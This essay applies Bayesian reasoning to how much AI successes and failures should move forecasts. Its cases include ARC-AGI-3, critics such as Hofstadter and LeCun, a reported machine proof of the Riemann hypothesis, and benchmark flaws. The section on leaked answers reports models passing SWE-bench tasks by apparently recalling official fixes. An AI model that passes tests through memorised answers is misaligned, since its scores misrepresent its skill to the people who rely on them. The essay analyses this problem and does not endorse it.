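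The March score was much weaker evidence about what such systems could ever do. Imagine an observer who is 50% sure that no system based on a language model will learn unfamiliar games efficiently. If that is true, a score under 1% in March was almost certain, say 99%. If it is false, the score was still quite likely, say 60%, because early models usually fail at things that later ones manage. The observer's confidence should have risen only to about 62%. To reach 95%, they would have needed to think a score that low had only about a 5% chance if their belief was false.

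The September score should have changed their mind much more than the March score. Suppose they thought a score above 60% by then had a 2% chance if the limit was real and a 20% chance if it wasn't. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% then lowers their credence that the limit is real from 62% to about 14%. All these likelihoods are invented, but it would be hard to choose reasonable ones that made the March score more informative than the September one.

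By November, anyone who knew the September scores should have expected a slightly newer model to do at least as well. The first perfect score therefore added little to the evidence from the earlier score of 99.9%.

In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, but it doesn't contain strategies for the games. GPT-6 Astra's standard score varied from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort allowed, while its adapter score never fell below 96.7%. Much of the model's difficulty in the standard setup therefore came from losing its earlier reasoning.

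Anyone who had said that models couldn't work out unfamiliar rules should give the adapter result full weight, because the model still had to discover the rules itself. But the 30 points still missing from the standard score in November could be cited by someone who had said that models needed special support. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup. The standard score is also the fairest one to compare with March's, although the testers had since reworded the prompt to encourage models to carry notes forward.

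ARC Prize had itself predicted that even when AI systems solved the games, they would need many more actions than people. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation published its old hypothesis alongside this result and said the hypothesis still held for brute-force methods but not for the leading models.

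### Three earlier examples

*Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (June 2022) describes nonsense questions that the cognitive scientist and his colleague David Bender put to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. When asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, GPT-3 answered toast and fruit. It also gave a date on which Egypt had crossed the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that its answers had no concepts behind them. He allowed that networks which could also see, hear and act might eventually form flexible concepts, and said that his record of predicting the future was not impressive.

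The LessWrong post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* soon showed that GPT-3 often did recognise nonsense if the prompt warned it to expect some and told it to reply "yo be real". One commenter explained why the warning makes success less impressive. A model might assign a 1 in 10,000 probability to a question being nonsense without the warning, and 1 in 3 with it. To become 80% sure, it would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 40,000 without the warning, but only 8 with it. Crude clues, such as a prime number and a politician in the same sentence, might provide a ratio of 8 but probably not 40,000. Later that year, however, another commenter reported that OpenAI's new ChatGPT handled all of Hofstadter's questions without a warning.

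*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes a June 2023 interview in which Hofstadter spoke of the trauma "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He mentioned progress in chess, Go, translation and poetry, and said that AI might surpass human intelligence in five years, or perhaps twenty. He thought models still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but he no longer took much comfort from that. He had apparently voiced similar fears in private since at least 2014, so the year after his article does not account for the whole change.

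In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explained this, so a system trained only on text would never learn it, even one as advanced as a "GPT-5000". By 2023, OpenAI's chatbots were correctly saying what would happen to the object. LeCun did not change his general view. That June, as Citi Newsroom reported, he said that systems trained purely on text had no understanding of the real world, and that most human knowledge has nothing to do with language.

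A correct answer about one table doesn't show that a model understands physics as well as a child does. But LeCun had argued that text could never teach the answer, not just that the question would be difficult, and his reason was wrong. He could have kept the general view with less confidence, or found a better argument for it.

In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies greatly overpromise and underdeliver, and doubted that AI would be an exception. He bet Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, $500 that by January 2029 no AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms.

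About three months later, a reader gave the same exam to GPT-4, which scored 73 out of 100. This was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he admitted. He didn't concede the bet, but gave himself only a 10–15% chance of winning it by luck.

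If an even mix means that each of the six exams has a separate 50% chance of an A, Caplan's earlier expectation gave Barnett an 11% chance of winning. Caplan's new estimate was 85–90%. A change that large needs a likelihood ratio between about 46 and 73, or roughly six bits of evidence, from a single exam. The update makes sense only because Caplan had thought an A so soon was very unlikely. A reader of *AI Bet!* had already criticized his base rate, pointing out that someone who always predicts disappointment will be right 95% of the time but miss every technology that matters.

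### What a failure commits its user to

Each of these critics took failure on an easy task, whether observed or predicted, as evidence of a serious limit. By conservation of expected evidence, a critic who treats failure as strong evidence should also update when a system succeeds. The two updates don't have to be equal, because their sizes depend on how often the critic thinks systems with and without the limit would fail.

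| Systems with the limit fail | Systems without it fail | A failure multiplies the odds of the limit by | A success divides them by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 9.9 | 90 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 5% | 10 | 1.9 |

All three critics in the table give a failure about the same weight, but a success should change their views by very different amounts. LeCun's argument fits the top row, or something even more extreme, because he thought a text-trained system had no way to learn the answer. If Hofstadter thought that only a system with concepts could recognise nonsense, he belonged there too. A critic in the bottom row thinks a system with the limit will pass half the time through luck or crude clues, so they can reasonably remain sceptical after one success, provided they gave that estimate beforehand.

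Enthusiasts should update too when AI fails a task thought trivial. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson recalls a 2022 email debate in which Pinker, Hofstadter and two other sceptics were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Anyone who took GPT-3's fluent answers as strong evidence that it understood the world should have lost some confidence when it answered as if Egypt had crossed a bridge.

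Systems also change between a failure and a later success, so ChatGPT's good answers are hardly evidence about whether GPT-3 had concepts. But they do matter to people who argued from GPT-3's failure that a whole approach to AI would not work.

### Does the weakness just move?

The best reply to the symmetry demand is that developers give famous failures special attention. They may train on the published questions, or on many similar ones, and correct those answers while the underlying weakness still causes errors on other questions. New variants of a task help test for this, and the early results were mixed.

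The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3, when warned about nonsense, was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) wrote new questions and asked GPT-3 to respond with an answer, "I don't know", or "yo be real" for nonsense. The warning brought out some ability to recognise nonsense, and GPT-3 did better than chance in a small sample, but it was not reliable. It dismissed some meaningful questions as nonsense and said it didn't know whether someone could put a tomato on top of their driver's license. It correctly said that Buffalo would see a solar eclipse on 8 April 2024, then said the same about 7 April.

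Caplan first wondered whether his original blog post had leaked into GPT-4's training data, though knowledgeable friends assured him that it hadn't. He then gave GPT-4 a midterm from a completely new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest in the class, and Caplan compared himself to doubting Thomas after touching the wounds. But *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on questions from recent finals by a University of Rochester economist. In 2023, an A on one economist's exam was therefore poor evidence of how the same model would do on another's, and GPT-4's success on Caplan's midterm did not show that the weakness had gone.

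The ARC-AGI series is a longer test of the same reply. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 53% on the first version but only 3% on the second, as would be expected if the weakness had just moved. Scores on the second version then rose too. The winning entry in the foundation's yearly competition scored 24% in 2025, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91%. When the foundation released the third version, leading models again scored almost nothing, and this time it took about six months for one, GPT-6 Astra, to exceed 60% in the standard setup. It was tested on private games deliberately made unlike the public examples, so it was already facing new variants.

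The repeated failures are weaker evidence of a single deep limit than they seem. The foundation designs each version to measure whatever gap remains between people and machines. As long as there is one, its designers will probably find tasks that expose it, whether the cause is one deep limit or several smaller ones that developers are steadily removing. The time each version lasts is more informative. The first lasted about five years and the third about six months, which is surprising if one unchanged weakness caused all the failures.

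Some weaknesses may still not show up in any of these puzzles. The games in the latest version have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive, but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and the best performance where answers are easy to check. The first prediction is too loose to test much, since almost any new system will have some problems. The second is better, because it would be wrong if the model did equally well whether or not answers were easy to check. For a fair test, Marcus would need to name some open-ended tasks and estimate how often a system without the weakness would fail them.

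## Tasks experts had called impossible

People expect an AI system to fail a task that experts have called impossible, so a pass is far more informative than a failure. How much an expert can learn from a pass depends on whether "impossible" meant a very small probability or a probability of zero.

### Priors of zero

Someone who is completely certain that no machine could prove a famous conjecture gives the possibility prior odds of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise. They will stay certain as long as they can explain what they see in some other way. If a company announces a machine proof, they have to conclude that the proof contains an error or that a person secretly wrote it. More evidence only pushes them towards stranger explanations. Once it rules out every explanation they had allowed for, they have seen something they gave zero probability, and applying Bayes' rule would mean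 dividing zero by zero.

Strong evidence can overcome a very small prior probability, but it can't change a prior of zero. Suppose an observer gives a one-in-a-million chance that a company will announce a genuine machine proof this year, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will announce a false one. After an announcement, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the proof is false. Several independent programs then check the proof and accept it, which the observer thinks would happen to only one false proof in ten million. The odds are now 10,000 to 1 that the proof is genuine.

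The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice to assign probabilities of 0 and 1 only to statements that are logically false or logically true. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland, in which he begged its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would have given a small probability, perhaps one in a million, even to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Someone who gave it zero probability would still not believe it after any number of astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

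### The gap between 1% and 0.01%

Cromwell's rule doesn't determine how small a probability should be, and people often treat all small probabilities alike. In conversation, 1% and 0.01% both mean that something won't happen. But in odds, they are about as far apart as 50% and 99%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, or about ten bits, takes someone from 1% to 91%, but from 0.01% to only 9%.

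The gap also matters when there are many tasks. An expert who gives each of 100 tasks a 1% chance that AI will pass it in a given year should expect about one pass a year. If the chance is 0.01% each, the expert should expect about one pass a century.

Forecasters can rarely show which of these numbers was right. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI a 1% chance of passing a task, another gives it 0.01%, and an onlooker trusts them equally. If the AI passes, the onlooker should give the first forecaster 99% of the weight. If it fails, the second forecaster gains only about a seventieth of a bit. It would take about 460 such failures to offset a single pass, so a forecaster can be far too confident in this range for years before anyone notices.

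### When the expert may be mistaken

An expert's tiny probability usually follows from a view about how the field works, and that view may be wrong. Suppose an expert is 95% sure of a view on which an AI system has a 0.1% chance of achieving some feat this year. They give 5% to being mistaken, in which case they think the chance is 10%. Their overall probability is then:

P(feat) = 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.095% + 0.5% = 0.595%

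If the feat happens, the probability that they were mistaken is the second part divided by the total:

P(mistaken | feat) = 0.5 / 0.595 = 84%

The feat was 100 times as likely if the expert was mistaken, enough to overturn prior odds of 19 to 1 in favour of their view. If the two rates also apply to a comparable feat next year, its probability is now 8.4%, about 14 times what the expert would have said before. A year without the feat would have lowered the expert's probability of being mistaken only from 5% to 4.5%.

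Most of the original 0.6% came from the possibility that the expert's view was wrong, so the exact probability within that view hardly matters. If it had been one in a million rather than 0.1%, the overall probability would still have been 0.5%. Someone who gives the feat a 0.01% chance overall, and agrees that it would have a 10% chance if their view were wrong, must therefore put the chance that their view is wrong below 1 in 1,000. Few people have a record of predicting new technology that would justify such confidence.

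*Probing the Improbable* (2008) made the same point about the risk of disaster from particle physics experiments. A safety report may calculate a minute probability, but an error in its theory, model or arithmetic is often much more likely than the disaster itself. The paper adds that this should matter even to a reader who is 90% sure that this objection fails. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, and allowing for errors would make it one in a million. A reader who gives the correction only a 10% chance of being right should still put the risk at about one in ten million, 100 times the reported figure.

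Not all tiny probabilities are suspect. The same paper notes that running a lottery requires getting probabilities below one in a million right. But a lottery's organisers know how it works because they designed it, while AI experts have no comparable knowledge of what the next system will be able to do.

The 10% is the weakest part of the expert's calculation. The answer depends heavily on how likely the feat would be if the expert were mistaken, and "mistaken" covers every alternative to their view, including some they haven't thought of.

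| Chance of the feat if the expert is mistaken | Overall chance beforehand | Probability of being mistaken, after the feat |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 34% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 84% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 96% |

### Replacing one view with another

The expert in this example had an alternative ready and had given it a probability. Many people work with one view until something happens that doesn't fit it. The economist Ortoleva (2012) proposed a rule for this case in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*. A person updates by Bayes' rule if they had given the news a probability above some threshold. Otherwise, they go back to the full set of views they might have held, each with its own weight, update those weights by Bayes' rule, and adopt the view that now has the most weight.

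Suppose the expert follows this rule with a threshold of 1%. Before the feat, they use only their favoured view, which gives it a 0.1% chance. That is below the threshold, so they reconsider when the feat happens. The alternative view now has 84% of the weight, so they adopt it completely and give the next comparable feat a 10% chance. An ordinary Bayesian with the same two views would have gone from 0.6% to 8.4%. Ortoleva's expert is therefore more confident before the surprise and changes more after it. With a threshold of zero, they would switch only after something their view had ruled out completely. This lets people who gave an event zero probability still learn from it, provided that one of their other views allowed for it.

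The main objection is that a person who switches views like this breaks Bayes' rule, and a bookmaker who knows how they will switch can exploit them. Before the first feat, Ortoleva's expert would sell a ticket for 10 cents that pays $100 if a second feat follows the first, with the sale cancelled if the first never happens. After the first feat, the expert values the ticket at $10 and will pay that to buy it back, losing $9.90. If the bookmaker has also sold the expert, for about a cent, a ticket that pays $9.90 if the first feat happens, the expert loses about a cent whether or not it happens.

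A loss of one cent is small, and *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2012) shows that people who almost always follow Bayes' rule, and only rarely replace their model, can suffer only small losses of this kind. The choice of threshold seems a more serious difficulty, because any result has a tiny probability if described in enough detail. An exact benchmark score to two decimal places might have had a probability below 1% even though nobody finds it surprising, and it would be absurd to change one's view of AI because of it.

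Ortoleva's rule also doesn't cover events that a person had never thought of. Philosophers call the discovery of a new possibility "awareness growth". The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it, reverse Bayesianism, under which the probabilities of the old possibilities shrink to accommodate the new one but stay in the same ratio. Suppose someone considered only two futures for an open problem, a human proof this century (60%) and no proof (40%). If they then realise that a machine might prove it, and give this 50%, the other two should shrink to 30% and 20%.

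Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that this can't be a general requirement, because becoming aware of a new possibility may change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening the partner had claimed to be working late, and suspects an affair. Another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although neither possibility is new. The same could happen with the open problem. If machines seem able to prove it because the necessary ideas are already in the literature, a human proof also becomes more likely relative to no proof.

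The counterexamples are convincing, but they give people little guidance. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general way to say which revision disturbs a person's old beliefs least, and neither account determines whether the new possibility should get 50% or 5%. People can set aside some probability for things they haven't thought of, as the expert did with their 5%, but they still have to guess how likely a feat would be under a theory nobody has described yet.

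### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann suggested that, apart from a simple known set, all the zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Mathematicians can use the positions of these zeros to estimate how often prime numbers occur. This conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, became the most famous open problem in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for solving each.

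On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that he released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, rather than an ordinary paper.

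The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the statement it proved exactly matched the expert-vetted one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one. The checks ran on an inert copy so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

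Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. Two years earlier, he had said that an AI able to prove the hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet", according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*.

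Someone who had thought a machine proof impossible could therefore no longer plausibly attribute the result to an error, but they could still point to Alpöge's part in it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he wrote that he had suggested combining two ideas from a simpler problem and had guided the work to the right setting, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. So the proof refutes the claim that AI could not make an essential contribution to solving the problem, but it doesn't settle whether Claude could have done so without a mathematician to choose the direction.

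### What forecasters had expected

Forecasts for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis moved much earlier in the year before the announcement, but not nearly early enough. In November 2025, the Metaculus forecast for a solution was December 2059, based on only 21 forecasters. Forecasters on the same site expected the next Millennium Prize Problem of any kind to be solved in 2031, so they evidently thought the Riemann hypothesis would be one of the harder ones. Mowshowitz reports that a Metaculus forecast for the hypothesis was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had reached 2035 just before the announcement.

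The mathematician Terence Tao had been more cautious. According to Williams, Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) dates the remark to about a month before the announcement. Neither source gives a probability, so 2050 may have been a considered median or a casual guess. Tao still thought AI was capable of serious mathematics. In *Math 2.0*, a talk from the same month, Tao (2026) said that AI could now solve many open problems once thought difficult, but that most problems at the frontier remained unsolved even with massive computation.

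Tao had also given a reason why this problem might remain unsolved. In March, Williams recalls, Tao said that solving it would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked before. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version that implies most of the same consequences. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the AI found hidden connections between old concepts and needed no new ones, contrary to what mathematicians had long expected. This fits Tao's second possibility and showed that AI could find such connections. Anyone who had expected the full hypothesis to remain unsolved because machines couldn't do this should have made a large update in October.

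Scientific American reported that earlier in the year, a team at Anthropic had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, but it soon gave up and turned to a related question. This failure was good evidence about the Claude model of the time but, like the early failures on ARC-AGI-3, weak evidence about later models.

The lowest recorded estimate came from Claude. The forecaster Peter Wildeford posted an exchange in which it put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks its biggest mistake was failing to consider that someone might be asking because a proof had already appeared. Suppose Claude initially gave a 0.05% chance that a proof had appeared, and people were 100 times as likely to ask the question in that case. Being asked should then have raised its estimate to about 5%.

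One can compare this with the other forecasts by converting their dates into probabilities for the same 40 days. The simplest way is to assume that a proof was equally likely in any month.

| Forecast | Years until a proof is 50% likely | Chance within 40 days | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus at face value (2035) | 9 | 0.8% | 6.9 bits |
| Metaculus if its active forecasters expected 2030 | 4 | 1.9% | 5.7 bits |
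| Tao's 2050, read as a median | 24 | 0.3% | 8.3 bits |
| Claude's 0.05% | about 150 | 0.05% | 11 bits |

The second row allows for stale entries. Many people on Metaculus don't keep their forecasts up to date, so Mowshowitz assumes that the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026. Suppose each entry is a single date, and a third of the entries are stale and later than 2035. The median of the active forecasts would then be the date before which a third of all entries fell, rather than half, and that might be several years before 2035. Even if it was 2030, stale entries would account for only about one of the seven bits of surprise.

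Assuming a constant rate probably understates how surprised the forecasters were. Anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have put less probability on the next few weeks than on a similar period in, say, 2030. The Metaculus date also allowed for a proof by anyone, with or without AI.

Forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems as a group were higher. In its 2025 surveys, the expert panel LEAP asked when AI would solve one of them or substantially assist in solving one. The median expert gave 10% by 2027 and about 20% by 2030, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30% for 2040, and another quarter gave more than 81%. If AI does this by 2040, the result will favour anyone in the second group over anyone in the first by at least 2.7 to 1, or about 1.4 bits.

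These numbers partly reflect the rules of the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. The process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem the institute had already recognised as solved. Mayland therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. A proof from November 2026 can't count before late 2028, so Mayland's 2% will turn out to be a good forecast of the question as worded, even though AI solved such a problem well before the deadline. The median expert gave 10% for the same date, which suggests that many of the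 others overlooked or ignored the rule.

Mayland's much higher figure for 2030 relied mainly on a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Press reports later suggested that this was the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. His timing was nearly right, but OpenAI announced a solution instead, in September 2026.

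Even after that, according to Williams, the panel's superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Five problems remained, so if the superforecasters had divided the 10% evenly, the Riemann hypothesis would have received about 2%. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* closed higher, at 58% with 182 forecasters, but some or all of them may have answered after the news about Navier–Stokes.

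Other sceptics gave no probability. Häggström recalls that Gary Marcus, in September 2024, accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting an ambition to have AI solve the Riemann hypothesis. That remark fits a probability of 5% by 2026 or of one in a million, and by the earlier calculations these would call for very different updates.

### Doubting the machine and doubting the statement

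Hardly anyone who doubted that AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis doubted the hypothesis itself. In late 2024, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* was 92%, on the condition that someone settled it by 2100. The chance of a machine proof by some date is the chance that the hypothesis is true, multiplied by the chance that a machine proves it by then if it is true. At 92%, doubt about the hypothesis adds only about an eighth of a bit to the surprise of a machine proof, and the rest comes from doubt about when a proof would come and who or what would find it.

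The 92% is an odd sort of probability because standard probability theory requires certainty about every logical truth, even unproved ones. A perfect reasoner would have been sure of the answer all along, but real mathematicians have to treat an open problem as uncertain. Whether a machine will find a proof this year, however, is an ordinary question of fact, so Cromwell's rule applies to it.

In another result from October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which nobody had proved but many researchers had assumed in their own work. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for a list of true-or-false variables that satisfy a set of conditions, each involving up to three of them. According to the hypothesis, any method for solving 3-SAT needs an amount of work that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. The AI's proof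 was checked by computer, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

Suppose an observer was 95% sure that the hypothesis was true, and thought that if it was false, AI had a 10% chance of refuting it by the end of the year. They would have given the refutation a 0.5% chance, so it surprised them by 7.6 bits. But 4.3 of those bits came from their belief in the hypothesis and only 3.3 from their doubts about AI, so the refutation doesn't show that they had underestimated AI by a factor of 200.

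The first part, the chance that the hypothesis is false, cancels when the observer compares two views about AI. Suppose that, if the hypothesis is false, strong AI has a 20% chance of refuting it in time and weak AI has a 2% chance. An observer who thought the hypothesis had a 5% chance of being false multiplies both figures by 5%, so the likelihood ratio is still 10. The ratio is the same for any starting chance above zero. If the observer gave the hypothesis no chance of being false, both figures become zero and Bayes' rule gives no answer.

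The refutation also affects other claims of impossibility. Researchers had shown that various other problems had no fast solution if the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. Those problems may still be hard, but that argument no longer gives any reason to think so. Even before the refutation, someone who was 95% sure of the hypothesis, and had no other reason to think such a problem was hard, should have left some probability for a fast solution, however carefully researchers had checked the proof linking the two.

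## What a pass is evidence for

An AI system may pass a test because it has become better at a wide range of tasks. But its developer may have trained it narrowly for that kind of test, the answers may have been in its training data, or people may have helped it. The task may have been easier than anyone believed, or the developer may have tried many tasks and announced only the successes. Each would make a pass more likely, so an observer who considers only broad ability will update too far.

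### Two tests and three explanations

Suppose a model passes a hard test whose questions have been on the internet for a year. Before the test, an observer gave a 20% chance to a broad advance in the model's abilities, 20% to a flaw in the test that would let an ordinary model pass, such as leaked answers, and 60% to neither. The model then passes a second test of new, unpublished variants of the questions.

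| Explanation | Prior | Chance of passing the public test | After that pass | Chance of passing the new variants | After both passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad advance | 20% | 60% | 41% | 60% | 82% |
| Flaw in the test | 20% | 70% | 48% | 10% | 16% |
| No advance | 60% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 2% |

For the public test, multiplying each prior by the chance of passing gives 12%, 14% and 3%. These add up to 29%, the overall chance of a pass, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors. The pass doubles the probability of a broad advance to 41%, but a flaw is still more likely. If the observer had overlooked flaws and added the 20% prior for a flaw to "no advance" instead, they would have ended up 75% sure of a broad advance.

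The new variants separate the two leading explanations because leaked answers help little on them. If the model had failed them, the probability of a broad advance would have dropped from 41% to 24%, close to the initial 20%. The variants would also have been the better test to run alone, since a pass would have raised that probability from 20% to 71%.

New variants are much less useful for detecting narrow training. A model that has practised on thousands of similar questions might pass new variants half the time. If 50% replaces 10% in the table, the second pass raises the probability of a broad advance to only 50%. The observer instead needs a different kind of task that requires the same ability.

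A model can be much better than its predecessors and also have seen the answers. The table treats these explanations as mutually exclusive, so proof of a leak would reduce the chance of a broad advance to zero. Suppose instead that the two are independent, and that with leaked answers an ordinary model passes 70% of the time and a much better one 85%. An observer who learns of the leak should then be 23% sure of a broad advance, close to the original 20%. Finding a flaw in the test cancels most of the update from the pass, but it isn't evidence that the model is weak.

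### Leaked answers and faulty marking

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real issues in public Python software. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and AI developers began reporting scores on it when they launched new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores that February.

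OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One task's tests required a function with a particular name, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. Other tests checked for features from a different problem.

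The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could pass them honestly and all the other tasks were sound, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Passing such a task is better evidence that the solution leaked into the model's training data than that the model is skilled. If a good programmer who had never seen the official fix would pass 2% of the time, and a model that remembered it would pass half the time, each pass multiplies the odds that the model remembered the fix by 25. In one case, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning a parameter that the tests required but the description did not explicitly ask for, and it recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

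OpenAI then used another model to prompt systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three could reproduce some of the official fixes or descriptions. Google's model reproduced both the fix and the description for one task when given only its identification number.

Bad tests reject good solutions, while leaked answers let a model pass tasks it couldn't otherwise solve, so 80.9% could understate or overstate the model's skill. Small improvements are especially hard to interpret. The best score had risen by six percentage points in six months, or 30 tasks, which is about how many of the nearly impossible tasks GPT-5.2 solved.

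The audit also affects how to judge forecasts. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey expected a best score of 88% by the end of 2025. Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions explained the shortfall, because other analyses put the error rate at 5–10% and the many models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI's audit implies a higher error rate, and the 87% is weaker evidence that the problems were sound if models remembered some of the solutions. Someone who forecast 88% may therefore have judged the models' skill correctly but not anticipated the marking errors. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

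### Two headline scores

Sometimes a genuine score is reported with a misleading comparison. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), found that this ranking seemed to be based on a comparison with candidates who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Compared with first-time takers, GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile overall and about the 42nd on the essays. Compared with those who passed, it scored at about the 48th percentile overall.

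Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how OpenAI had graded the essays. People who had doubted that a language model could reach a passing score still had good reason to update, but they needed to reverse much of any update they had based on the claim that GPT-4 beat nine candidates in ten.

A similar correction followed o3's result on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, when the previous best was 2%. Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. It said the gap might be because OpenAI had used more computation, better supporting software or a different selection of problems. The public version was also a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December. As with the two setups for ARC-AGI-3, a score measures a model together with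 the software and computing power used to run it.

The lower score could also have meant that OpenAI had trained on the benchmark's problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which many people learned only after the announcement. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them. Because the lower score had several ordinary explanations, it was only weak evidence that OpenAI had broken this agreement.

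Even 10% was five times the old record. According to Epoch AI, the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, almost exactly the 40% that the median AI Digest respondent had forecast. Anyone who sharply lowered their expectations after the April test would have had to raise them again within months. By autumn 2026, AI systems were solving famous open problems, whose answers nobody could have leaked.

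### How much help the system had

An AI can't look up the answer to an open problem, but people can still give it ideas. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI on research problems whose solutions they haven't published. In its first round, in February 2026, anyone could try any system, and according to Nature, nobody could independently check whether people had helped the systems. OpenAI thought at least five of its model's ten attempts were probably correct, but the model had worked with some expert feedback.

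For the second round, the organisers ran the models themselves, without human help, and 30 mathematicians examined the answers. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems basically right. Observers no longer had to guess how much of the result to credit to people. But the problems and models had changed since February, so comparing the rounds doesn't show how much the earlier human help contributed.

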